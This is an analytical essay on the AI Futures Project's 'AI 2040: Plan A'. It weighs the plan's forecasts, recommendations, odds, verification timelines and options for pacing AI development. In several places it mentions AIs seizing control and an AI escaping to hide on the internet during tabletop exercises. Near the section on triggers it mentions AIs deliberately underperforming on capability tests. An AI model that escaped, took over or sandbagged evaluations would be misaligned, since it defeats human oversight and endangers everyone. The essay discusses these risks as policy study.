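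### The case for writing a policy out as a story

In October 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argued that anyone who proposes an AI policy should try to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. If they can't, the policy probably has a serious flaw. Unlike ordinary scenario planning, which explores a range of futures, this method tests one plan in detail.

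One of its examples is the aim of beating China to AGI. Suppose the United States wins, and China's leaders respond with an emergency programme that will catch up in a year. A scenario writer then has to decide what America does during that year. It could sabotage the Chinese programme, offer to share the technology or just enjoy the economic growth, and each choice leads to a different outcome. People can support "winning the race" without having thought about what to do next.

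A story can also show that a policy misses the main problem. Making AI companies legally liable for harm might prevent some dangerous public releases. But in *AI 2027*, the leading company is internally using an AI that it isn't sure it can trust, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The threat of a lawsuit would do little to change the company's decision. The AI Futures Project accepts that liability could still help as part of a larger set of policies, or if the main danger is criminals misusing AI. In such cases, it suggests asking how likely it is that events would unfold in a way that lets the policy help, and how implausible the author had to make them to get that result.

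The project found a flaw in its own plan this way. The plan called for the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had automated coding, but much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist yet. The project added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, which changed its view of what governments should do first. The problem could easily have stayed hidden in a general argument for a treaty.

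An author who controls every character can make any plan succeed, so the project also asks whether "the world is in equilibrium", meaning that nobody in the story is ignoring an obvious way to serve their own interests. For example, a country that has signed a treaty may look for ways to cheat. A reader objected in the comments that this standard fails when leaders act on ego or impulse, but the project allows leaders to act against their interests if the author explains why. Tabletop exercises help with both problems because the plan's author doesn't control the other players.

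Passing the test doesn't make a policy good. The project compares the test to requiring a blueprint from a builder. A blueprint makes it easier to reject a bad bid, but it isn't enough to win the contract.

### When an assumed date looks like a finding

The detail that makes a plan easier to check can also make it too convincing. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this, and thinks the biggest risk of writing a scenario may be anchoring on it too heavily. People tend to rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them. It is also hard to show in a story which parts the author is sure of, because few people want to read lines such as "with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI".

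Dates are especially easy to misread in this way. The AI Futures Project's Plan A says that AI companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI "within the next 1 to 10 years", but that a concrete scenario needs a concrete timeline. A reader may forget the range and remember 2030.

Thomas Larsen's estimate gave the 2030 date some support, but writing a plan around an estimate adds no evidence for it. Treating Plan A as a separate forecast of 2030 would therefore count the same opinion twice.

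Newspapers similarly confused the most likely year in *AI 2027* with a median, despite the clarifying note that Kokotajlo and colleagues had added. If readers misunderstood the date in a scenario meant as a forecast, they could easily misunderstand one in a plan, where most of the debate is about the policy and few people have a reason to check the date. The conjunction experiments support this only by analogy, because Tversky and Kahneman added causes rather than years to events.

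Removing the date would weaken the plan. The AI Futures Project noticed the missing verification technology because its scenario required an agreement before a particular milestone. It is better to work through the same plan with several dates. The project itself suggests trying a later one, which would give China time to build its own supply of chips. An earlier date needs the same test, because it might leave no time to develop the verification technology.

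## In AI 2040: Plan A, what is forecast and what is recommended?

*AI 2040: Plan A* is the AI Futures Project's advice to American policymakers, written as a history of 2027 to 2040. In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. After the United States and China make a deal in 2029, they declare their AI chips, inspect each other's data centres and pause training new AIs for about six months. Most of the world joins them by the end of the year.

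Research restarts in 2030 and continues until AI reaches top-expert level in 2035. The countries then pause again while researchers work out how to make more powerful AIs trustworthy. In 2040 regulators loosen the rules, and development continues towards superintelligence.

### Sorting the claims

In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo said that the main proposals in *AI 2040: Plan A* are recommendations and that everything else is a prediction of what would happen if governments carried them out. This distinction covers most of the scenario, but it doesn't fit claims about the world before any deal, or dates that the authors picked to start the story.

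| Kind of statement | Examples | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Background forecast | Companies will probably build AI smarter than humans within 1 to 10 years; none will slow down alone to reduce the risk | No such AI by mid-2036; a leading company slows down alone |
| Assumed date | Without a deal, AI research would be fully automated in 2030 | Nothing directly, though the plan might not work with another date |
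| Recommendation | The United States and China agree to slow down; companies make their AI research public | The action would do harm, or another would do more good |
| Conditional prediction | With the deal in force, the economy grows by half in 2032 and most Americans lose their jobs | A similar deal has different effects |

The case for the plan depends more on the background forecasts than on any date. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who finds the scenario so implausible that he struggles to know where to start. Mowshowitz thinks Lee is wrong about AI, but says that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose the plan. That seems right, since they would be accepting the plan's burdens to protect against something they don't think is coming.

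The recommendation itself has four principles:

- **Buy time.** Governments forbid the rapid feedback loop in which AI automates AI research.
- **Total research transparency.** Companies publish how they train their AIs, while customers' use of AI stays private.
- **Diffuse AI broadly.** Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.
- **Reversibility.** If the deal collapses, the countries destroy the computing power built since it began. Otherwise a new race would start with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much.

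This list also includes a prediction. Kokotajlo expects slower, public research to let other companies catch up without any further policy, but he could be wrong.

The scenario's conditional predictions are its most dramatic part. Hamamoto reports that AIs and robots do about 20% of all work by value in 2032 and 85% in 2035. The government's annual dividend to every American adult rises from $45,000 to about $1 million over the same period. The share of Americans with jobs falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038, although the 80,000 Hours summary gives 8% by 2036–37. Kokotajlo expects today's political factions to break up and new ones to form around questions nobody is arguing about yet.

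The authors are confident only of the broad picture, and they have changed some of the figures since July, when Astral Codex Ten reported a dividend of $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Hamamoto cites, doubts that any realistic path leads to 50% growth in one year, and notes that even 50% over five years would be extraordinary for a rich country. Mowshowitz also finds the economics too optimistic but thinks the plan would survive much slower growth. The main argument for the deal is the danger of a race, so it would still hold if the dividend were smaller. Slower growth would probably also mean slower job losses, since growth and job losses both come from AI taking over people's work.

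Some statements are part recommendation and part forecast. In the scenario, people outside the United States receive an average dividend of only $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the authors recommend a dividend with some foreign aid, but that the ratio of foreign to American payments is their guess about what American politics would allow. He would want foreigners to get more, and eventually as much as Americans.

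The deal is also partly a prediction, because *AI 2040: Plan A* can recommend that an American president offer it but can only predict whether China would accept.

### Where 2030 came from

In the story, the president has to act before an unrestrained race would have automated AI research, so the authors had to choose a year for that. According to Hamamoto, they used the year by which Thomas Larsen thought this had even odds of happening, just as they had used Kokotajlo's for *AI 2027*. Larsen started the project and had the final say on its content. The authors wanted their scenarios to cover different parts of the range of dates they considered possible.

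So 2030 was one author's estimate, and it was already old when it was published. The AI Futures Project had spent most of the previous year on the scenario, so Larsen's estimate probably dates from about the middle of 2025. His co-authors also disagreed with each other. When *AI 2027* came out in spring 2025, its authors' medians for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035. Kokotajlo has said that events will probably move somewhat faster than in Plan A. In the July interview he gave even odds that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, before the scenario's deal begins.

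The scenario also describes what would happen without a deal. The Automated Coder would arrive in early 2030, the Superhuman AI Researcher in mid-2030, Top-Expert-Dominating AI in late 2030, and superintelligence in early 2031. The launch post gives a slightly earlier date for superintelligence, 2030.

The date in the title is even less of a forecast. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten that the climb to superintelligence resumes in 2040 for the sake of the story. If the AIs of 2040 said they needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, he thinks people should wait until then.

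### The authors' odds

Every author who gave odds thinks governments probably won't adopt Plan A. Five of them put the chance between 3% and 15% in Eli Lifland's comparison of the possible plans, a supplement on the scenario's site that Hamamoto reproduces. In August, Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising the Kokotajlo interview, gave the range as 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it". The looser wording could account for the higher figures. Kokotajlo has also changed his estimate since publication, according to Lawfare.

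The table gives those odds along with Lifland's median estimates of how each plan would turn out if the United States tried it starting in early 2029. "Takeover" means that AIs with unintended goals seize control.

| Plan | From Automated Coder to AI capable of takeover | Chance of avoiding takeover | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | about 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
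| B: sabotage China's AI projects, spend the lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through American regulation | about 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | about 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | about 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

A further option, Plan S, would halt the development of more capable AI for at least several years. Lifland didn't score it.

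All five authors consider the race the most likely path, but only Larsen gives it as much as 50%. Kokotajlo and Romeo Dean put it at 30%, Ryan Greenblatt at 28% and Lifland at 25%. Four of the five therefore think an all-out race probably won't happen, though they don't agree on what will happen instead.

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. His colleagues agree on that ranking but disagree on the size of the gap. Their estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover run from 70% to 81% under Plan A, and from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Greenblatt) under the race. Plan A would therefore improve that chance by at least 60 percentage points on Kokotajlo's estimates and by at most 26 on Greenblatt's.

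Even the recommended plan is dangerous by these numbers. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15% and compares it to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Greenblatt (2025) labeled an earlier set of plans with the same letters and put the risk of takeover at 7% for the best of them, which was ten years of slow development under strong international cooperation. The figures in the new comparison may be higher partly because Lifland's medians include clumsy versions of each plan.

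### Why an unlikely plan can still be good advice

Marius Hobbhahn, whose reaction Mowshowitz quotes, first thought Plan A was "unrealistic" because too many improbable things had to go right for it to work. He then decided that the problem was very hard and that this was the best plan anyone had. Kokotajlo defends the plan by arguing that it's worth recommending what would be good even to people who probably won't listen.

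That can make sense given Lifland's estimates, which put the chance of avoiding a takeover at 72% under Plan A and 25% under the race. If a campaign makes Plan A one percentage point more likely and the race one point less likely, it lowers the overall chance of a takeover by 0.47 points, whether Plan A started at 3% or at 15%.

But low odds can be a sign that campaigning won't achieve much. If the same effort could shift three percentage points of probability from the race to Plan C+, the chance of a takeover would fall by 0.6 percentage points. Working for Plan C+ would then do more good, even though it's the worse plan.

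It also matters whose refusal makes the plan unlikely. If a president has a 12.5% chance of offering the deal and China has an 80% chance of accepting, the chance of a deal is 10%. A president who is considering the offer should find this encouraging, because the main obstacle is the president's own reluctance. If the two figures are swapped, the chance of a deal is still 10%, but China would probably refuse the offer, which is a real objection to the advice.

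Strong evidence against Plan A would therefore suggest that China would refuse the deal or could cheat undetected, that the deal would do more harm than *AI 2040: Plan A* predicts, or that another plan, equally difficult politically, would do better. The last is hard to test now because, as Larsen (2026) points out in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, nobody has publicly worked through a rival proposal as a scenario in nearly as much depth. Larsen asks people to do it.

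Tabletop exercises provide a little evidence on how the deal might work in practice. The AI Futures Project has run about ten in which the players start from an informal agreement to try something like Plan A. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that these ended much better on average than exercises without one. Roughly two still ended in an AI takeover, and in another the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. About ten games run by the plan's own authors are too little evidence to estimate how likely it is to work, but they can show how it might fail.

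### Does it assume that America chooses well?

In the scenario, America is wise "by narrative fiat", as Alexander puts it in Astral Codex Ten, while every other country behaves as the authors think it really would. This is a fair assumption for advice to the American government, because the scenario is meant to show what would happen if the government followed the advice.

It causes more trouble for the predictions. In the story, America makes a good decision in 2029 and keeps making good decisions for a decade, such as sharing out the new wealth and giving its regulators the power to say no. Alexander says the authors' excuse is that trustworthy AI forecasters will guide voters and politicians. The scenario therefore shows the effects of a deal followed by ten years of unusually good government, and Lifland's 72% is a better guide to the effects of the deal alone.

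The two exercises that ended in takeover show what could happen if governments were less careful. The players limited the computing power available for AI development but didn't require companies to make their research public. Few people could work with the AIs, so safety research made little progress. After a couple of years a new American administration lifted the limits, and companies raced to superintelligence with the main safety problems unsolved.

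Richard Ngo, who helped the authors improve the plan, called its approach "selective optimism" and complained that readers can't tell which parts to aim for and which are there for realism. Mowshowitz replied that any story has to follow one path and mix hope with realism, and that having no story would be worse. Larsen pointed readers to a supplement that separates the goals from the parts included for realism. Kokotajlo felt "a bit bad" about the confusion and said the authors could have been clearer. His seems the better answer, because readers shouldn't need a supplement to find out what a policy proposal recommends.

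### Is there a political path to the deal?

A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post argued that the politics needed much more work. To want the deal, a president would have to believe that superintelligence is coming and that AI policy can't be separated from rivalry with China, and most politicians treat those as separate subjects. The reader also asked why a government that feared the AI companies wouldn't just take them over, since it has the legal powers and voters dislike the companies. A takeover would threaten the plan's goal of spreading AI across dozens of firms.

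Relations between the two countries in 2026 aren't promising either. Before President Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, *AI Safety*, a commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), predicted little agreement on AI. The AI policy commentator Séb Krier has said that Plan A gives too little attention to Taiwan and the difficulty of a deal with China.

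AI 2040: Plan A argues that China would have good reasons to accept, because it shares the fear of losing control and of social upheaval, and because it is currently behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people in Washington know what is politically possible today but are bad at predicting what will be possible after AI has changed the world. Politicians have completely reversed their positions on AI within two years before.

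The project's other exercises, of which there were about 90, offer some support for this. They began a few months before AI automated AI research, with no agreement in place. In three or four, the players shut down most data centres and began rebuilding under international control, much as in Plan A. They did so because an AI had escaped and was hiding on the internet. This suggests that a frightening incident could produce the missing political will, but the deal might come too late to prevent the harm.

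Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies before asking China to do the same, because China would take the request more seriously from a country that had already made some of the sacrifice. The project also argues that slower American progress would slow China, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. At a Senate hearing in September, according to Hamamoto, Kokotajlo suggested cutting the share of computing power that leading companies spend on AI research from about half to something like 10%.

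A US president can start the plan without China's consent, which makes it better advice. Starting would also test the plan's prediction about China early. If American companies slowed down and Chinese companies kept going at the same speed, the prediction would be wrong, and the next step would be much harder to justify.

### Could better algorithms defeat limits on chips?

Plan A relies on chips because they are easy to count and hard to make. In the LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post, one reader objected that researchers who are free to share ideas could discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Inspecting large data centres wouldn't stop that. The reader wanted to restrict AI knowledge to people with security clearances and make spreading it a serious crime, which is almost the opposite of Plan A's transparency.

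One of the authors replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AIs are safe, although he was open to it if there were political will and a way to limit the damage. Another participant asked what would happen if only the American and Chinese governments had the dangerous method. Each could use it in secret, so the deal would last only if both were too afraid to do so.

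The authors also pointed out that Plan A slows the search for better algorithms. It steers progress towards using more computing power, because people can switch off a data centre but can't withdraw an idea once it is known. A commenter replying on the LessWrong copy of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* added that sudden breakthroughs needing far less computing power than the leading AIs use have been rare, and asked why Plan A would make them more common.

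Publishing all research could speed up progress by letting many more people build on it. The first reader noted that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, spread because Google published it. The rules against rapid progress would have the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect would be larger. Alexander accepts that the deal couldn't survive once a university's computers were enough to train a dangerous AI, which is one reason he wants to finish the job within a decade or two.

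Another participant proposed "Plan A*", which would heavily restrict the supply of chips but let algorithms improve. They thought this could gain 15 to 30 years on its own. Kokotajlo made a good argument for it in his interview, though he was discussing something else. If a deal lets countries build chips and then collapses, they can immediately race with all of them, whereas countries that never built the chips would first have to spend years building factories and data centres. Plan A can match that delay only if countries really do destroy their newer data centres when the deal fails. However, if Plan A* collapsed, nobody could destroy the better algorithms developed under it.

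### Would a longer halt be better?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen. But he doubts it would work as written, because he thinks people who rely on AIs to help solve alignment will probably settle on wrong answers and proceed anyway. He also thinks trying Plan A might produce evidence alarming enough to make governments switch to Plan S.

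AI 2040: Plan A says Plan S might be better than its own proposal. Plan S is simpler, so well-meaning regulators would be less likely to get it wrong. The main objection is that it probably wouldn't last. The treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons held for decades before expiring in 2026, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

The case for a long halt depends heavily on how likely a deal is to collapse each year. If the yearly risk is 5%, a deal has a 57% chance of surviving the 11 years from 2029 to 2040, so even Plan A would be a gamble, and the chance of surviving 25 years is only 28%. If the yearly risk is 1%, those chances rise to 90% and 78%, and a long halt looks much more attractive.

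AI 2040: Plan A also warns that if a halt collapsed, researchers would have learned less about controlling advanced AI, because they wouldn't have had more advanced AIs to study. A secret project could also catch up with the legal projects during a halt, whereas under Plan A the legal projects could speed up to stay ahead.

Supporters of a longer halt need some idea of how to use the extra time. One participant in the LessWrong thread suggested raising human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide whether to build superintelligence at all. A Plan A author replied that doing this for most of the population would be almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely within 60. If that's right, the halt would have to outlast almost any arms treaty to serve this purpose.

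Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would move towards Plan S if he became convinced that deals like this could stay stable for decades. If he decided that even a ten-year slowdown meant simply trusting the Chinese government not to take over the world, he would want a faster plan.

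## What happens to a plan for 2030 if the date moves?

Kokotajlo's reasons for switching plans concern China and the stability of treaties, but a change in the forecast would affect the plan too. A reader of Astral Codex Ten wished Plan A had described how its advice would change with the observed rate of progress. The scenario covers only one rate. In it, the United States and China make their deal in 2029. The AI Futures Project calls this "only in the nick of time" because, without the deal, companies would fully automate AI research in mid-2030.

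### Counting back from the date

Suppose governments need a deal in force before companies fully automate AI research, and neither side will trust the deal without equipment to check that the other is complying. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a news summary of the plan, puts the time needed to develop this technology at one to two years. Subtracting that from the date of automation gives the latest start:

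| AI research fully automated | Latest start, if the equipment takes two years | Latest start, if it takes one year |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | December 2025 | December 2026 |
| December 2028 | December 2026 | December 2027 |
| Mid-2030 (the scenario) | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 |
| December 2037 | December 2035 | December 2036 |

A deal in 2029 works for the scenario's own date but comes too late for the dates in the first two rows. In July, Kokotajlo's even-odds date was the end of 2028, and the authors' November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 matches the top row or an earlier date. If that forecast is right, the deadline for starting on equipment with a two-year lead time passed seven months before Plan A came out.

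Nobody knows the date, so it's more useful to ask how likely the equipment is to be late. Suppose the chances given by the invented forecaster, whose most likely year for human-range AI was 2028, apply to automated research instead. If the equipment takes a year, the chance that it comes too late is 8% if work starts in January 2027, 24% if it starts in January 2028, and 35% if it starts in January 2029. She therefore has a good reason to start now, even though her median is 2031.

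*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano as giving roughly a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. If he's right, even equipment that takes only a year to obtain has at least about a one-third chance of arriving too late.

The one-to-two-year figure is a rough estimate for development and excludes negotiation and installation. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, an appeal for recruits, described the field as in its infancy and short of skilled people, money and coordination. But the hardware firm Amodo is already building a pilot system on a single rack of AI chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The system taps the network traffic and repeats some of the calculations to check that the chips did what their owner declared.

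The lead time also depends on what has to change. Redesigning a chip takes more than two years, but adding a component to a circuit board may take only a few months, and new firmware a month or two. With a 2027 date, governments would have to rely on the quicker methods. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that if they had prepared nothing, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while. A late start makes a deal much more expensive, but not necessarily impossible.

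### What the authors changed

In the scenario, the international deal comes before any serious domestic regulation. Rodriguez and Cox report that less than three weeks after publication, Kokotajlo wanted to reverse that order.

In August the AI Futures Project published four tentative ways to slow American AI companies, after about a week's work. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Companies could later resume training if they used, say, at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for published safety research. Instead of setting these minimums, the government could forbid companies to use an AI for AI research until perhaps nine months after its training finished. Ideally, the project would cap the risk each company creates, as judged by outside assessors,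 but it thought this would take more preparation and be easy to do badly.

The project thought the government could impose some limits almost immediately, so a domestic slowdown could provide the time needed for an international deal. On 18 November, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies should use no more than 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable, starting in January 2027. They estimated that this would delay the intelligence explosion by a year, and wanted governments to use that year to set up Plan A or Plan S.

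In the top row of the table, a year's delay would move automation from December 2027 to December 2028. If work on equipment that takes two years began in January 2027, it would then finish one month after automation instead of 13.

The estimated delay is uncertain. Larsen had written in July that a tenfold cut in computing power for research would make the intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8 times. Still, a cap would buy far more time than the other measures under discussion:

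| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one large training run by six weeks while research continues | 2–3 days |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new AI for AI research | 2 weeks |
| Waiting 60–90 days | 2 months |
| Capping capabilities research at 15% of computing power | 1 year |

The first three estimates come from *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), a reply to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei has proposed legislating the 60–90-day wait, and Anthropic has committed to trying the 14-day version.

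Lifland and colleagues also began to use more urgent language. On 10 November, they called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because companies weren't on track to align a SAR. On 1 December, Lifland said the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate Plan A or Plan S. If the talks fail because China is determined to race, he said, the United States should resume as slowly as it can without losing, while trying to slow China down, as in Plan B.

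The authors still want an international deal, but they no longer think America should wait for one before slowing down. The shorter forecast explains only part of this change, because they had already put domestic regulation first by August, when Lifland's median for the Automated Coder (AC) was still 2030.

### If progress slows instead

Suppose chips run short or the software feedback loop is weak, and human-range AI arrives only in the late 2030s.

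If AIs were still a decade away from automating research in 2027, an emergency pause that year would lose most of its purpose. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if America halted, so America can't pause alone for much longer than that. It would have used up its lead too early and might not have one when it needed to pause. Plan A's ceilings on capability, which rise from 2030 to 2035, wouldn't restrain companies that couldn't reach them. The large dividend for people who lose their jobs could also wait.

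Preparation would cost little by comparison. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo estimates single-digit billions of dollars for the initial verification hardware, plus 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre. Some of that equipment would be obsolete by 2037, but the engineers would know how to build its replacement. Harack (2025) argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* that early research and policy work makes later agreements easier by reducing their cost and the security concerns they raise.

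The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends preparing without committing to a slowdown. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, its researchers Fist, Khan and colleagues propose measures that they think make sense even for people who disagree about how fast AI will advance. One is for the United States to use its talks with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them.

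The nine-month rule would also do little harm if AI progress is slow. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a nine-month-old AI has less than a fifth of the newest AI's horizon, so the rule would slow research a lot. If it doubles every two years, the older AI has more than three-quarters of the newest one's horizon, and the rule would slow research much less. The AI Futures Project hopes this will make the rule acceptable to people who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming.

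A deal signed in 2029 would be at greater risk. If dangerous AI wasn't possible until 2038, the deal would have to last nine years before it prevented anything. With a 5% risk of collapse each year, it has a 63% chance of lasting that long. Plan A allows a further 11 years for getting safely to superintelligence, and the deal has a 36% chance of lasting all 20 years. The yearly risk might well be higher, because leaders would be paying for inspections and accepting limits while the danger they had been warned about failed to appear.

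Chips would also become harder to control. According to the news summary, Plan A assumes it will take about ten years before people can assemble untraceable computing power. If that period starts in 2029, it ends in 2039, when a slow-progress world would need the controls most. Meanwhile, the legal stock of chips would keep growing, adding to what Tom Davidson, in a critique that Larsen cites, calls the "dry tinder" for a new race.

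In a slow world, governments would probably do better to keep the ability to make a deal and sign it later. The plan's parts then fall into three groups:

| How the part depends on the date | Parts |
|---|---|
| Worth doing at any date | Outside auditors in AI companies; verified figures on how companies use computing power; better security; talks with China; research on verification |
| Needs a minimum lead time | Verification equipment in data centres; the international deal; a regulator able to judge risk |
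| Fails if the date moves far enough | Signing in 2029; leaving domestic regulation until after the deal; the 2030–2035 schedule of ceilings |

Plan A is much more flexible about when a pause ends than about when it begins. In the scenario, countries resume training in January 2030, but Larsen says they could stay paused if they weren't confident they could prevent theft of the AIs. Kokotajlo also allows the pause to continue indefinitely if researchers haven't solved alignment.

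### Calendar dates or triggers?

A government could avoid choosing a date by tying its rules to a measured level of AI ability. The rules would then take effect whenever AI reached that level, whether in 2027 or 2037. In August the AI Futures Project was confident that strict limits should start at roughly the AC, and suggested tracking ability with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index.

People may not recognise when an AC arrives, since no company ever has to make the choice that defines one. The project warned that AI might pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agreed that the AC had arrived. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months and regulators take six months to agree, the horizon will more than triple in the meantime.

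Anthropic's own threshold for accelerated research shows how this can happen. METR thought the company's AIs from July might already have crossed it, but Anthropic didn't say the threshold had been met until November. Outsiders couldn't check either judgment.

If only one company can see that it has crossed the trigger, and the rule restrains only that company, its rivals can overtake it, so it has a strong reason to keep quiet. A rule that restrains every company as soon as one crosses would require auditors to have access to every company's unreleased AIs. Companies could also train their AIs to do badly on the test, though the AI Futures Project thinks auditors would probably catch this by retraining the AIs on the tested skills and having other AIs review the company's research.

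Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, sees a different measure, perplexity, as a possible basis for coordinating a slowdown. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts text, so better models have lower scores. It's a single number that auditors could compute on text the company hasn't seen. But training an AI to reason can make it much more capable without making it better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity alone could miss some important progress.

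Even a perfect measure doesn't help if the response is slow. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) compares waiting for dangerous AI to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. You might know exactly where the edge is and still find that the brakes are weaker than you thought.

If a slowdown takes a year to organise and the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the horizon grows tenfold in that year, so the trigger has to be set at a tenth of the dangerous level. If it takes two years, the trigger has to be set at a hundredth. Public AIs have already reached 27 hours, so if the danger starts below about 270 hours, a trigger that leaves a year to organise should already have gone off.

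Westover also argues against the risk caps that the AI Futures Project called ideal in August. Nobody knows how to show convincingly that an AI capable of great harm is safe, so assessors would have to rely on disputed judgments while under heavy pressure to approve it. Companies could then carry on dangerously with official approval.

Calendar dates avoid these arguments because everyone knows when January 2027 begins, and no company can hide it. But a cap that starts on a fixed date applies whether or not dangerous AI is close, so it does more harm if the forecast is wrong. It seems sensible to use dates for preparation and triggers for the most burdensome restrictions, since preparation costs little and takes a known amount of time. That works only if governments set the triggers well below the danger level. For someone who expects a SAR in 2027, there may be no trigger level left that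 is low enough.

### Acting early or waiting

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. The statement did not call for an immediate slowdown. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try to slow AI eventually, and thinks they will use a flawed method if nobody has developed a good one.

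Slowing down now is more controversial, even within the AI Futures Project. In August, everyone on the team wanted to try moderate limits immediately. Some thought strict limits would also be clearly good, while others thought they would be neutral or only slightly good, partly because the team disagreed about when the AC would arrive. Early limits set a precedent and give regulators practice, and a government that plans to wait may change its mind. But early limits mostly add time before the AC, and the project thinks time is more valuable later, when researchers would have more capable AIs to help with safety and the risk of going too fast would be greater.

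In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants to slow AI development but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay its benefits. Such delays can harm people who need those benefits soon. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease a few years before researchers found a cure.

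A pause might also be hard to end. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on investors' momentum, so a pause would probably turn into an "AI winter" with little research funding. The author thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace says she thinks there is little risk of stopping for an extremely long time. She compares the worry to that of someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they never get warm again.

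Investors might well leave after a complete halt, especially if AI still seemed far from replacing researchers. They would have less reason to leave under a cap on research, because companies could use the freed computing power to serve more customers and keep earning money. If AI is as useful as its supporters expect, someone would have a strong reason to restart after a halt, though that might not happen quickly.

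The risk of losing to China depends on how long the slowdown lasts. The AI Futures Project puts America's present lead at four to eight months, but a halt could last about a year because Chinese companies would have fewer new American AIs and methods to copy. *America First* asks whether the United States could slow AI progress alone, since no other country can produce a frontier model. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends "AI safety in parallel", which is less ambitious than a full treaty. Either approach could start sooner than Plan A's deal, but a unilateral slowdown could last only as long as the lead.

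Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about whether a domestic slowdown would allow enough time to make a SAR safe. Amodei thinks companies and governments can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and Lifland reads him as believing that a domestic slowdown could be enough. Lifland thinks the work would take many years and therefore require China's cooperation. A later arrival date wouldn't settle this, because they could agree on the date and still disagree about how long it takes to make a SAR safe.

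If the date is 2027, the speed of lawmaking matters too. Hashim and colleagues think federal legislation within a few months is unlikely but possible, and are more hopeful about the states. In November, a report commissioned by California's governor recommended giving the state power to cap automated AI self-improvement and to order emergency shutdowns. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January 2027, about a month after the latest start date for one-year equipment in the table's top row.
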